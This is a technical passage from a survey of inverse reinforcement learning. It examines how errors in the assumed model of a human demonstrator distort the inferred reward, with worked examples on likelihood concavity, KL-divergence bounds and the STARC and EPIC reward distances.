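In a sequential task, the probability of an action depends on where it can lead, and this can violate even plain log-concavity. In Hong and colleagues' 3×3 grid example, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)). The exponent is lowest at θ = 5 and rises on both sides, so the log-probability has a minimum there and is not concave.

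A two-step trip has the same feature. A visitor to a town can stop at a café, worth 7 to them, or walk on to a junction, where one road leads to a museum worth θ and the other to a park worth 10 − θ. If the visitor is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and no discounting, walking on is worth max(θ, 10 − θ). They walk on with probability 95% at θ = 0, 12% at θ = 5, and 95% at θ = 10. A learner who sees only that the visitor passed the café can infer that they probably aren't indifferent between the museum and the park, but not which one they prefer.

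The choice at the junction shows which destination the demonstrator prefers, so the log-likelihood of the whole trip could be concave in θ even if that of an individual choice is not. This is true under the maximum causal entropy model. The value of reaching the junction becomes log(e^θ + e^(10−θ)), which is still convex in θ. But this value is added in the log-probability of walking on and subtracted in the log-probability of then choosing the museum, so it cancels when the two are summed. At θ = 5 the second derivatives are as follows.

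| Trip | Choice at the café | Choice at the junction | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the café | −0.21 | none | −0.21 |
| Walk on, then museum | +0.79 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Walk on, then park | +0.79 | −1.00 | −0.21 |

Every trip has the same downward curvature, which is at least about 0.045 for all θ from 0 to 10. A whole trip is therefore strongly log-concave over this range, even though the café choice on its own curves upward.

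Gleave and Toyer carry out this cancellation for tasks of any finite length, including ones with random transitions. They weight the log-probability of the choice at step t by γ^t. When the demonstrations follow the same transition model that the learner assumes, the soft values of all the intermediate states cancel in expectation, leaving

L(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t;θ)] − V_soft(s_0;θ) + constant

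When rewards are linear in θ, so is the expected total reward. The soft value of the starting state is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. For each fixed policy this total is linear in θ, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. L is concave because it is the expected total reward minus this soft value.

The ordinary likelihood, which counts every choice equally, is also concave. When γ is below 1, the intermediate values no longer cancel completely and leave −(1 − γ) times the soft value of each later state, but these terms are concave too.

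Concavity also helps the learning algorithm. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) concludes from it that, with linear rewards, any point where the likelihood stops rising is the best fit overall, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a worse local maximum.

The cancellation depends on soft values. If the visitor is Boltzmann-rational and really has θ = 10, the slope of the expected log-likelihood jumps from 0.12 to 1.79 as θ rises past 5, which is impossible for a concave function. This does no harm here, because the slope stays positive all the way up to 10, but the proof no longer applies and the lack of concavity might do harm in another task. The guarantee also doesn't hold for rewards that aren't linear in θ, such as neural networks. Nor does it hold if the learner has the wrong transition model, because the values it expects no longer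 match the states that the demonstrator reaches.

### Random transitions and finite data

Gleave and Toyer warn that the cancellation is exact only in expectation, because the transitions in a finite sample won't match the transition model perfectly. *Fast Rates* gives an example in which this mismatch makes the likelihood non-concave. A demonstrator starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal chance. The demonstrator then chooses between a and b again. In this second choice, a earns θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing.

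The learner sees one trajectory, in which the demonstrator takes b, lands in y and takes a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 at the point halfway between them. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave, since a concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. This happens because b is a gamble between x and y, but the single trajectory by chance contains only y, so nothing cancels the value of x.

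A learner can avoid this problem by minimising the soft value of the starting state minus the average observed reward. This loss replaces chance outcomes with their expected values. *Fast Rates* shows that it is convex for every dataset and agrees with maximum likelihood when data are unlimited. If transitions are deterministic, it also agrees with maximum likelihood on finite data.

### How often does the condition hold?

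Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. They note that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether it should typically hold, and list this as a limitation for future work to address.

The criticism is fair for the assumption as Hong and colleagues state it. With finitely many actions, the assumption fails whenever the reward has at least as many parameters as there are actions, as it does in most problems of interest. The average condition is much weaker. Later work makes it fairly easy to understand for the maximum causal entropy model with linear rewards and correct transitions.

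In that setting, *Fast Rates* derives an explicit formula for the curvature. For each action available at a step, the demonstrator can expect some long-run total of each feature, and the formula uses the covariance of these totals across actions. The curvature is the sum of these covariances over the steps of a trajectory, up to a factor set by the noise. The KL divergence in the bound must then also be the sum over the steps. A direction in parameter space has zero curvature only if moving along it leaves the behaviour unchanged. The paper also proves that the directions with zero curvature are the same at every θ, so one can look for them at any convenient θ.

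If there are no flat directions, a bounded parameter set is enough to give a positive c. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance varies continuously with the parameters and is positive everywhere, so it has a positive minimum on any closed and bounded set. This shows that a positive c exists, but it could be tiny. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses this argument for games among very large populations.

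Flat directions are unavoidable if the reward can be any function of state and action, because potential shaping changes such a reward without changing the behaviour. In that case c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate's objection to assuming a unique best fit applies here too, since strong concavity would imply uniqueness. The guarantee therefore covers only families of rewards too narrow to contain two that differ only by shaping, or only in states that the demonstrator can't reach. Curvature doesn't show whether a family that narrow contains the demonstrator's actual reward.

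Observing the demonstrator in several environments can also remove flat directions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds up the curvature from each environment and chooses the next environment for a demonstration by how much curvature it would add in poorly covered directions. The aim is to save demonstrations, and the method needed up to five times fewer than the alternatives tested. Choosing environments this way can also help against model error if the model is about equally accurate in all of them.

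In this setting a learner can compute the curvature before seeing any behaviour. With Gleave and Toyer's weighting, the demonstrator's data enter L(θ) only through a term linear in θ, so the curvature depends only on the features, the transitions and the assumed model, which the learner knows. The model error K(θ*) is harder to measure, because doing so would require knowing what the demonstrator wants.

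## How tight is the guarantee?

The guarantee in the previous section limits the squared error in the reward parameters to 2/c times the KL divergence between the true and assumed models, where c is the smallest curvature of the learner's log-likelihood. No smaller constant would work in general. But c is very small when people's choices are nearly certain. The bound can then be much larger than the actual error, and the actual error can also be very large.

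### A case where the bound is exact

The bound equals the squared error in the earlier example of the dial with no end stops. There, the learner assumes a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, so c = 1. If the person always aims b too high, a learner with unlimited data infers θ* + b, and the squared error is b². The KL divergence between two such distributions with means b apart is b²/2, so the bound is 2 × b²/2 = b².

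This works for every b and for any other variance v, because c is then 1/v and the KL divergence is b²/(2v). So for any c, the guarantee would fail for this person if its constant were below 2/c.

Other biases do less harm at the same KL divergence. If the person aims correctly but with variance 2 instead of 1, the KL divergence is 0.153 and the bound permits an error of up to 0.55. The learner nevertheless infers θ* exactly. The argument for unlimited data explains the difference, because it gave

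(c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ K(θ*) − K(θ̃)

where K(θ) is the KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the assumed model's policy at θ. For the person who aims too high, the assumed model fits perfectly at the wrong θ, so K(θ̃) is zero and nothing reduces the bound. For the unsteady person, K(θ̃) equals K(θ*) and the right-hand side is zero. A learner with plentiful data can detect a poor fit. The most damaging biases are the ones it can't detect, because they make someone act exactly as the assumed model predicts for a person with a different reward.

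### Near-certain choices

The inattentive person choosing between A and B now picks at random in 1% of choices instead of 2%. The true probability of A is 0.99σ(θ) + 0.005, while the learner assumes σ(θ). The table is for a learner who limits θ to values between minus and plus the true gap, which makes c equal to σ(θ*)(1 − σ(θ*)).

| True gap | Inferred gap | KL divergence | Actual error | Bound on error |
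|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.00007 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 3.76 | 0.0006 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 0.0032 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5.23 | 0.0098 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

The bound is nearly exact for mild preferences and still good at a gap of 4, but at a gap of 8 it is almost three times the actual error. The inferred gap now cannot exceed log(0.995/0.005), or about 5.29, so the actual error still grows without limit as the true gap grows.

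The bound is loose at a gap of 8 because c is the curvature at the edge of the range, about 0.0003. The curvature at the inferred gap of 5.23 is 16 times higher. Allowing a wider range of rewards loosens the bound further. If θ can lie between −10 and 10, the bound for a true gap of 4 rises from 0.26 to 5.2, although the learner still infers 3.76.

A better bound uses the curvature h at the inferred gap, which the learner knows. In a choice between two options, the curvature changes by at most a factor of e for each unit that θ moves. If Δ is the size of the error, it follows that

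K(θ*) ≥ h(e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this bound for maximum causal entropy models and uses it to control sampling error, but the bound works equally well for model error. Here it is 0.243 at a gap of 4, where the actual error is 0.242, and 2.78 at a gap of 8, where the actual error is 2.77. The bound holds without any limit on θ.

### The worst case

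Random choices make a strong preference look weaker than it is. Choices that are more consistent than the model predicts make it look stronger, and this error can be much larger. Suppose the true gap is 8 and the person always picks A. The assumed model predicts a B about once in 3,000 choices, so the KL divergence is only log(1 + e^(−8)), or 0.0003. Yet a larger gap always fits someone who never picks B better, so the learner's estimate goes to the top of its allowed range. The same happens at a true gap of 12, where the KL divergence is 0.000006.

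This example doesn't depend on continuous actions, hand-picked data or strange quirks. It also satisfies the strict definition of a small model error that Hong and colleagues use for their instability theorem. If the person follows the assumed model exactly for gaps below 8 in size and is perfectly consistent for larger ones, the KL divergence is at most 0.0003 for every reward. The learner at least gets the direction of the preference right.

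For one-step softmax choices with linear rewards, the largest possible error has an exact description. The learner's best fit matches the average features of the person's choices, and from this one can show that

K(θ*) − K(θ̃) = KL(π̃(·;θ̃) ‖ π̃(·;θ*))

averaged over states. (If θ̃ is at the edge of the allowed range, the left side may be larger.) The assumed model's own policies at θ̃ and θ* must therefore be at least as close as the assumed and true models are. Conversely, for any two parameters whose predicted policies are that close, a person could have one reward and act as the model predicts for the other. So the worst error for a given KL divergence is exactly the greatest distance between two such parameters. This is Skalse and Abate's separation condition with KL divergence as the measure of closeness.

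For two options and a KL divergence of 0.001, the worst error is 0.09 if the person is indifferent, 0.38 if the true gap is 4, and infinite if the true gap is 8.

### The average score and the condition number

KL divergence measures the size of a bias but ignores its direction. A more informative quantity is the average score at θ*, which is the slope of the learner's expected log-likelihood at the true parameters:

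g = E[∇ log π̃(a|s;θ*)]

The average is over the person's actual behaviour, so g is zero if the assumed model is right. With two options, g is the true probability of choosing A minus the assumed probability.

At the inferred parameters θ̃ the slope is zero, unless θ̃ is at the edge of the allowed range. Between θ* and θ̃, then, the slope has to change by exactly g. If the curvature lies between c and C in every direction, the slope changes by at least c and at most C per unit of distance, so

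‖g‖/C ≤ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖g‖/c

The ratio C/c is a condition number, a measure of how much a calculation can amplify errors in its inputs. For the normal distribution it is 1, and the score gives the error exactly. For two options, C is 0.25, and the condition number depends on the range of θ. It is 1.3 if θ lies between −1 and 1, about 14 between −4 and 4, and about 750 between −8 and 8.

With 1% of choices random, the score is −0.0048 at a true gap of 4 and −0.0050 at a gap of 8. Behaviour changes by almost the same amount in both cases, but the error in the inferred gap is 11 times larger at a gap of 8. The estimate above puts the error between 0.019 and 0.27 at a gap of 4, and between 0.020 and 15 at a gap of 8. The second range is so wide that it establishes little more than that the learner will make some error.

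With several parameters, the score also shows when rare choices matter. Recall the traveller whose trains differ in speed on some days and in price on others. If price differs on only one day in a hundred, the curvature in the money direction is small. But if the traveller picks at random in 1% of all choices, the score in that direction is reduced by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and rarity does no harm. Problems arise when the traveller's bias is much worse on the rare days, because averaging over all days then hides most of it.

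Like the KL divergence, g depends on the true reward, which is unknown. But a researcher who suspects a particular bias can simulate that bias for a range of plausible rewards and see how far each estimate would move.

### How fast the error grows

The bound that Hong and colleagues describe as linear in the model error is linear only for the *squared* reward error. With c = 1, a KL divergence of 0.0001 permits a reward error of 0.014, and halving the divergence reduces the permitted error by only 29%.

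The KL divergence is itself roughly quadratic in small, smooth deviations, so this is less serious than it sounds. If the person's probabilities all differ from the assumed ones by a small percentage, halving the differences cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, and the total variation and the reward error to about half. At a true gap of 4, for example, reducing the random choices from 1% to 0.5% lowers the KL divergence from 0.0006 to 0.00016 and the error from 0.24 to 0.13.

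The quadratic pattern fails when the model gives an action almost no probability and the person takes it many times more often than predicted. At a gap of 8, the inattentive person chooses B 16 times as often as predicted, and the KL divergence is about twice the total variation rather than far smaller. The average score still gives a linear bound. For one-step softmax choices with linear rewards, ‖g‖ is at most D times the total variation, where D is the largest distance between the features of any two available options. The reward error is therefore at most D/c times the total variation, averaged over states.

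Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) give a related upper bound in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their learner has to estimate hidden facts about each situation, such as what a user intends, before it can interpret the user's preferences. They separate the effect of wrong estimates from the sampling error, and their bound on this effect grows with the square root of the error in the estimates. This seems pessimistic for small errors, because with unlimited comparisons the average score gives a linear rate, as long as the estimated features vary enough to keep c positive.

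Without positive curvature, the error can shrink more slowly than the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the learner assumes a normal distribution with mean θ³ and variance 1, the true θ is 0, and the person aims 0.001 too high. The learner infers θ = 0.1, an error 100 times the bias, even though the KL divergence is only 0.0000005. Halving the bias reduces the error by only 21%. If the learner had used θ³ as its parameter instead, the error would have been 0.001, so any such result depends partly on how the learner parameterises the rewards.

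### From action values to behaviour and back

Many biases affect behaviour by changing the values a person assigns to actions. For instance, someone who misjudges the future has slightly wrong action values, then chooses among actions in the usual noisy way. Applying the guarantee requires knowing how much KL divergence a given error in the values produces.

Let u and v be two lists of action values, already multiplied by β, and move gradually from u to v. The KL divergence has an exact formula:

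KL(softmax(u) ‖ softmax(v)) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(v − u) dt

Here Var_t is the variance of the differences v − u when actions follow the softmax of u + t(v − u). If the differences span a range R, their variance is at most R²/4. The factor (1 − t) integrates to ½, so the KL divergence is at most R²/8. If no value differs by more than η, then R is at most 2η and the KL divergence is at most η²/2.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves the inequality in this last form, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) derives it from the smoothness of the log-sum-exp function. It allows adding any constant to all the values first, since that leaves the policy unchanged.

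Combined with the guarantee, the bound of η²/2 on the KL divergence limits the reward error to η/√c, which is linear in the error in the action values. Hong and colleagues get a weaker result for the biases they analyse. The last step of their proofs limits the KL divergence to 2kη, where k is the number of actions. With five actions and values that are wrong by at most 0.1, 2kη is 1.0 and η²/2 is 0.005. A linear bound is better for very large errors, but it doesn't need the factor k. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves that the KL divergence is at most R.

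The quadratic bound is close to exact when the person is nearly indifferent. Raising the gap between two options from 0 to 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.120, against a bound of 0.125. Raising it from 8 to 9 produces a divergence of only 0.00012. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* also proves that the divergence shrinks exponentially as the favourite option's lead grows. This makes it easier to predict behaviour from an imperfect estimate of rewards, but harder to infer rewards from behaviour.

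Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, analyse this opposite direction for language models and image classifiers. These models use a softmax to turn scores called logits into probabilities, so the logits correspond to action values. If no probability is below τ, the squared distance between two lists of logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. They also prove that the dependence on 1/τ cannot be improved beyond logarithmic factors.

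The variance formula gives a bound without logarithms. If every probability is at least τ under both u and v, this also holds at each point on the line segment between them. When both lists have mean zero, the variance of v − u at each of these points is at least τ times the squared distance between u and v, so the squared distance is at most (2/τ) times the KL divergence. The step from a gap of 8 to a gap of 9 confirms that a factor of order 1/τ is unavoidable. The gap changes by 1, but the smallest probability and the KL divergence are both 0.00012.

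Other recent lower bounds concern different quantities. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound on how much value a learner with limited feedback must lose when people's feedback is biased in a certain fraction of situations. A learner that can tell which situations are affected matches this bound up to constants. These bounds measure the quality of the final policy, and the reward parameters could be much further off.

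### Strong preferences elsewhere

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, find the same sensitivity in models of people's preferences. In the models they study, such as the two-option logistic model, the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Such a model predicts the probability of preferring i to j from the probabilities of preferring i to k and k to j. They prove that this prediction can be arbitrarily sensitive to the probability of preferring i to k when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

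In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. Two trained models both get the 2% right, but one learns 99.99% for i against k and the other learns 98.01%. Xu and Kankanhalli report that the first model then gives a probability of 0.96 that i is preferred to j, and the second gives 0.50. By their formula the first figure should be 0.995, so the disagreement is slightly larger than they report.

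Xu and Kankanhalli also trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One preference stayed at 99% while another varied in steps of five percentage points. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some of the large jumps occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the language model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore only partly supports their explanation.

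Near-certain choices also make learning slow when the model of the demonstrator is right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study learners that infer a reward from people's choices between a language model's answers. They note that an error in a choice probability can grow by a factor exponential in the range of rewards when it carries over to the reward. Comparing a good answer with a poor one teaches the learner little, because the good one almost always wins. Their algorithm compares new answers with those of a recent, improved version of the language model, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) similarly finds that the main term in a learner's losses depends on the curvature near the best options, while the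 worst-case curvature affects only a smaller term.

Close comparisons help against model error too. Suppose A is worth 8 more than B, and three other options are worth 2, 4 and 6 more than B. If a person chooses at random 1% of the time, the learner infers a gap of about 1.96 between each pair of neighbouring options. The four gaps add up to 7.86, an error of 0.14 instead of the 2.8 from comparing A and B directly. But a learner that only watches can't choose the comparisons. A driver who stops at every red light clearly prefers stopping, but reveals almost nothing about how much worse they think driving through would be.

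## Does the answer change when reward error is measured by its effect on decisions?

The answer does change, mainly in which preferences cause large errors. The theorems of Hong and colleagues use the distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, and by that measure the worst errors come from strong preferences. Many of those errors shrink or vanish when error is measured only by which policies the reward favours. The large errors then come from people with very weak preferences.

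### Why parameter distance misleads

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of ℓ2 distance because it can misrepresent how much an error in the reward affects decisions. For example, if a reward lists the worths of three options, A, B and C, then (1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) are 99 apart, but they rank the options, and all lotteries over them, in the same order. A machine that confused these two rewards would do no harm. The rewards (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.02 apart, but they rank everything in opposite orders. If the first were correct and a machine inferred the second, it would avoid A, the one option the person prefers.

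### The STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", defines a family of distances between rewards that ignore differences with no effect on how the rewards rank policies. The distances rely on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other through some combination of multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state s' but keeps its expected value for every state and action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

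Skalse and Abate use one member of the family, which takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, find the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Call this the canonical reward c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its norm, so that only its direction remains. (If c(R) is zero, leave it at zero.)
3. Take half the ℓ2 distance between the results for the two rewards.

As a formula:

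d(R₁,R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

For a single choice, shaping can only add the same constant to every option, so the first step subtracts the average. The reward (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (1, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Both have norm 0.816. Dividing by this norm gives (0.816, −0.408, −0.408) and (0.408, 0.408, −0.816), which are exactly 1 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5.

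The distance equals the sine of half the angle between the two canonical rewards. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The 60° angle in the example gives 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at right angles as about 0.5 apart, but the correct figure is 0.71. The distance is also 0.5 between any non-trivial reward and a trivial one, under which all policies do equally well.

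Finding the smallest equivalent reward is impractical in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues suggest replacing this step with a calculation of how much better each action is, in the long run, than following some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This needs only samples from the environment. They tested it on five rewards for a simulated robot arm, without halving the distance, so opposite rewards should be 2 apart. The estimate was 1.71 for a reward and its opposite, but 0.90 for a reward and a shaped copy of itself, where the true distance is zero. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which the calculation always counts as positive. The estimates put the five rewards in the right order, so the method can compare candidate rewards, but they are too rough to certify that a reward is safe.

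### What a small distance guarantees

Write J₁(π) for the total discounted reward that policy π can expect under R₁, and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. Suppose R₁ is the true reward and a machine acting on R₂ moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

The left side is the loss in true reward, and the bracket is the range of true reward across all policies. There is also a matching lower bound: for any two rewards, some move of this kind loses at least L times the same range times the distance. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds must agree with the STARC distance up to constant factors.

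The constants can matter a lot in practice. For a single choice among k options, U can be √(2k), because the two normalised rewards are 2d apart, two lotteries are at most √2 apart, and the norm of a canonical reward is at most √k/2 times its range. This value is about 2.4 for three options and grows with k.

Suppose the true reward for outcomes A, B and C is (1, 0, 0) and the learner infers (1, 0.1, 0). The distance is 0.045, so the loss is at most 11% of the range. The inferred reward rates getting B for certain as highly as a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C. A machine that chose B over that gamble would lose 10% of the range, so the bound is nearly exact. If the learner infers (1, 1, 0), at a distance of 0.5, the machine may choose B over A and lose the whole range.

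The guarantee is strict because it covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) are 0.46 apart even though A is the best option under both. If the first is the true reward and the second is the inferred one, a machine that reliably chose A would lose nothing, but one that settled for the second-best option would get 0 when the inferred reward predicted 0.9. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow a more permissive distance.

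### Why not EPIC?

An older and more widely used measure is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. It ignores differences due to shaping and scale, but not those due to S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution alone can make the EPIC distance between two rewards arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1, even though the two rank all policies the same way. The usual demonstrator models predict the same behaviour for both rewards, so even a learner with a perfect model and unlimited data could have an EPIC error close to the maximum. EPIC therefore can't be used to analyse how model error affects the inferred reward.

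EPIC has an upper bound on the loss, but Skalse and colleagues show that the bound scales with the ℓ2 norm of the true reward instead of the range of reward at stake. If three options are worth 100.01, 100 and 100, the norm is about 173 and only 0.01 is at stake, so the bound is very loose. EPIC also has no lower bound. But because it doesn't depend on the transition model, its upper bound holds in every environment at once. STARC trades this generality for accuracy in one environment.

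Skalse and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated how much a machine would lose by optimising one reward of the pair instead of the other. The correlation with this loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. The theoretical case for STARC is stronger than this experimental one, because the improvement is modest and random environments may not resemble those that people care about.

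### Errors that stop mattering

With only two options, the canonical reward is a single number and its negative, so the STARC distance depends only on which option is better. In the earlier examples of the inattentive chooser, the errors grew without limit as the person's preference got stronger, but they all have a STARC distance of zero.

With three options, the error is usually not zero, but it can still be small. Suppose A, B and C are worth 8, 6 and 0, and the person picks one of the three at random in 1% of choices. A learner that assumes the person is always Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers worths of 5.5, 3.5 and 0. After canonicalisation, the true and inferred rewards are 2.0 apart in ℓ2 distance, but their STARC distance is only 0.06, because most of the error is in the scale, which STARC ignores.

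A wrong noise level does not change the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the inferred reward. The same holds for the weight on randomness in the maximum causal entropy model. Skalse and Abate prove that this is true however the noise level depends on the reward, for example if people are more careful the more they care. They also prove that if the learner uses either noisy model, a wrong noise level is the only error that leaves the ranking exactly right.

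However, the noise level has to be the same in every state. Suppose a person makes decisions at home and at work, and the two kinds of decision come up at random, regardless of what the person chooses. In each place one of two options is better by 1, but the person has β = 2 at home and β = 1 at work. A learner that assumes β = 1 in both places infers a gap of 2 at home and 1 at work, so it treats decisions at home as mattering twice as much. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.16.

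Skalse and Abate also consider an easier standard, which only requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this standard for any demonstrator who gives every action some chance and whose most likely actions in each state are the best ones. The learner gives the most common action the highest value, so it identifies the best action even if its model is wrong about how often the demonstrator takes each one. This covers the inattentive chooser at any rate of inattention below 100%, but it excludes some demonstrators with sensible policies. For example, a maximum causal entropy traveller may usually take the direct train when a journey with connections is slightly better in theory, and the learner would then conclude that the direct train is best.

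### Which wrong models can a learner tolerate?

Let f be the learner's model and g the demonstrator's true one. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g produces is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

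The first condition is the most important because it keeps the inferred reward R_h within ε of the true reward R*. The second requires the learner to be equally accurate when its model is right. Without it, a model could count as robust just because the demonstrator's behaviour happened to avoid the cases where the model fails. The third ensures that some reward always fits the behaviour. It excludes a demonstrator who never makes a mistake, because the noisy models give every action some probability. The fourth only requires that the learner's model of the demonstrator be wrong.

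For models that never confuse two rewards with different rankings, Skalse and Abate find exactly which errors meet these conditions. Both noisy models are of this kind. Such an f is ε-robust to g if and only if f and g differ and

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some function t that moves every reward by a distance of at most ε. In other words, the demonstrator must always act exactly as the learner would expect of someone with a slightly different reward. The proof in one direction is short. If f(R_h) = f(t(R*)), then R_h ranks policies just as t(R*) does, and t(R*) is within ε of R*. For the other direction, let t(R) be any reward that the learner might infer from g(R).

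The optimality model fails the second condition, since rewards that rank policies very differently can share the same best policy. Once ε is small enough, the model isn't robust to any error, except when there is only one state and two actions.

The function t may freely rescale, shape and redistribute the reward. Beyond that, for ε below 0.5, it may move R by an ℓ2 distance of at most

‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε)

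This is the formula in Skalse and Abate's longer paper of November 2024. Their conference paper has ε/2 in place of ε because it leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition of the distance. The corrected limit is about twice as large. With ε = 0.1, the demonstrator can act as if their reward were off by about 20% of its canonical norm, rather than 10%.

The limit is proportional to the size of the canonical reward, so a bias that is harmless when a person's preferences are strong can do serious harm when they are weak. Suppose option A is worth x to a person, and options B and C are worth 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but acts as if B were worth 0.1, perhaps because it comes first on the menu.

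| True worth of A (x) | Total variation between true and assumed policies | STARC distance between true and inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.84 |

The model error hardly changes over the last three rows, while the reward error goes from minor to nearly as bad as possible. The parameter error is exactly 0.1 in every row.

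### No continuous model is robust to all small errors

Skalse and Abate proved that f is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation whose policies f could also produce if and only if f is ε/δ-separating, meaning that rewards more than ε apart always give policies more than δ apart. The earlier argument showed why separation is sufficient.

To show that it is also necessary, suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but f gives them policies within δ of each other. Let g agree with f everywhere except that it swaps these two policies. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, and a learner watching someone with reward R₁ infers R₂.

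They next prove that no continuous model is separating on the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a measure of the gap between policies that is small whenever their ℓ2 distance is small. Both noisy models are continuous, so the result applies to them under these assumptions.

The proof starts with any non-trivial reward R and a small positive number η. The rewards ηR and −ηR rank all policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. Both approach the zero reward as η shrinks, so a continuous model must give them policies less than δ apart once η is small enough.

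Skalse and Abate show that excluding small rewards by requiring a minimum ℓ2 norm doesn't avoid this. Suppose R is orthogonal to every trivial reward, and the same trivial reward T is added to both members of the pair, giving ηR + T and −ηR + T. By Pythagoras's theorem, both have norm √(η²‖R‖² + ‖T‖²), and a suitable T brings this up to any required value c. Adding T doesn't affect the rankings, so the STARC distance is still 1. The ℓ2 distance is still 2η‖R‖, so a continuous model still gives the two rewards nearly identical policies. The theorem therefore holds for any set of rewards that includes all those of some fixed norm c.

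Requiring rewards to have a minimum norm does not rule out people who are nearly indifferent between the options. With three options, for example, this requirement could exclude (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) as too small. Adding 10 to every entry gives (10.01, 10, 10) and (9.99, 10, 10), which both have norms of about 17.3, but a person with either reward is just as indifferent as one with the original, smaller reward.

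A cleverer continuous model won't help either. Skalse and Abate prove that if a continuous model's predictions depend only on how the reward ranks policies, and not on the reward's size, the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward. Shrinking a reward towards zero changes neither the ranking nor the predicted behaviour, so by continuity that behaviour must equal whatever the model predicts for the zero reward.

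### How much near-indifference matters

The failures in the proof all involve people who are nearly indifferent between all their policies. A person with β = 1 chooses A 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time if A is worth 0.01 less. A model error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

This case is the safest when measured by parameter distance, since an error of half a percentage point shifts the estimate by only 0.02. But it is the most dangerous when measured by STARC distance, because STARC divides the loss by the total amount at stake, which is tiny here.

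Skalse and Abate concede that failures close to the zero reward are "not too concerning" on their own, since few people are likely to have such rewards and learners are unlikely to infer them. The fixed-norm version of the theorem, which they find more worrying, isn't much worse, because the trivial reward T only makes the same near-indifferent people look like people with larger rewards.

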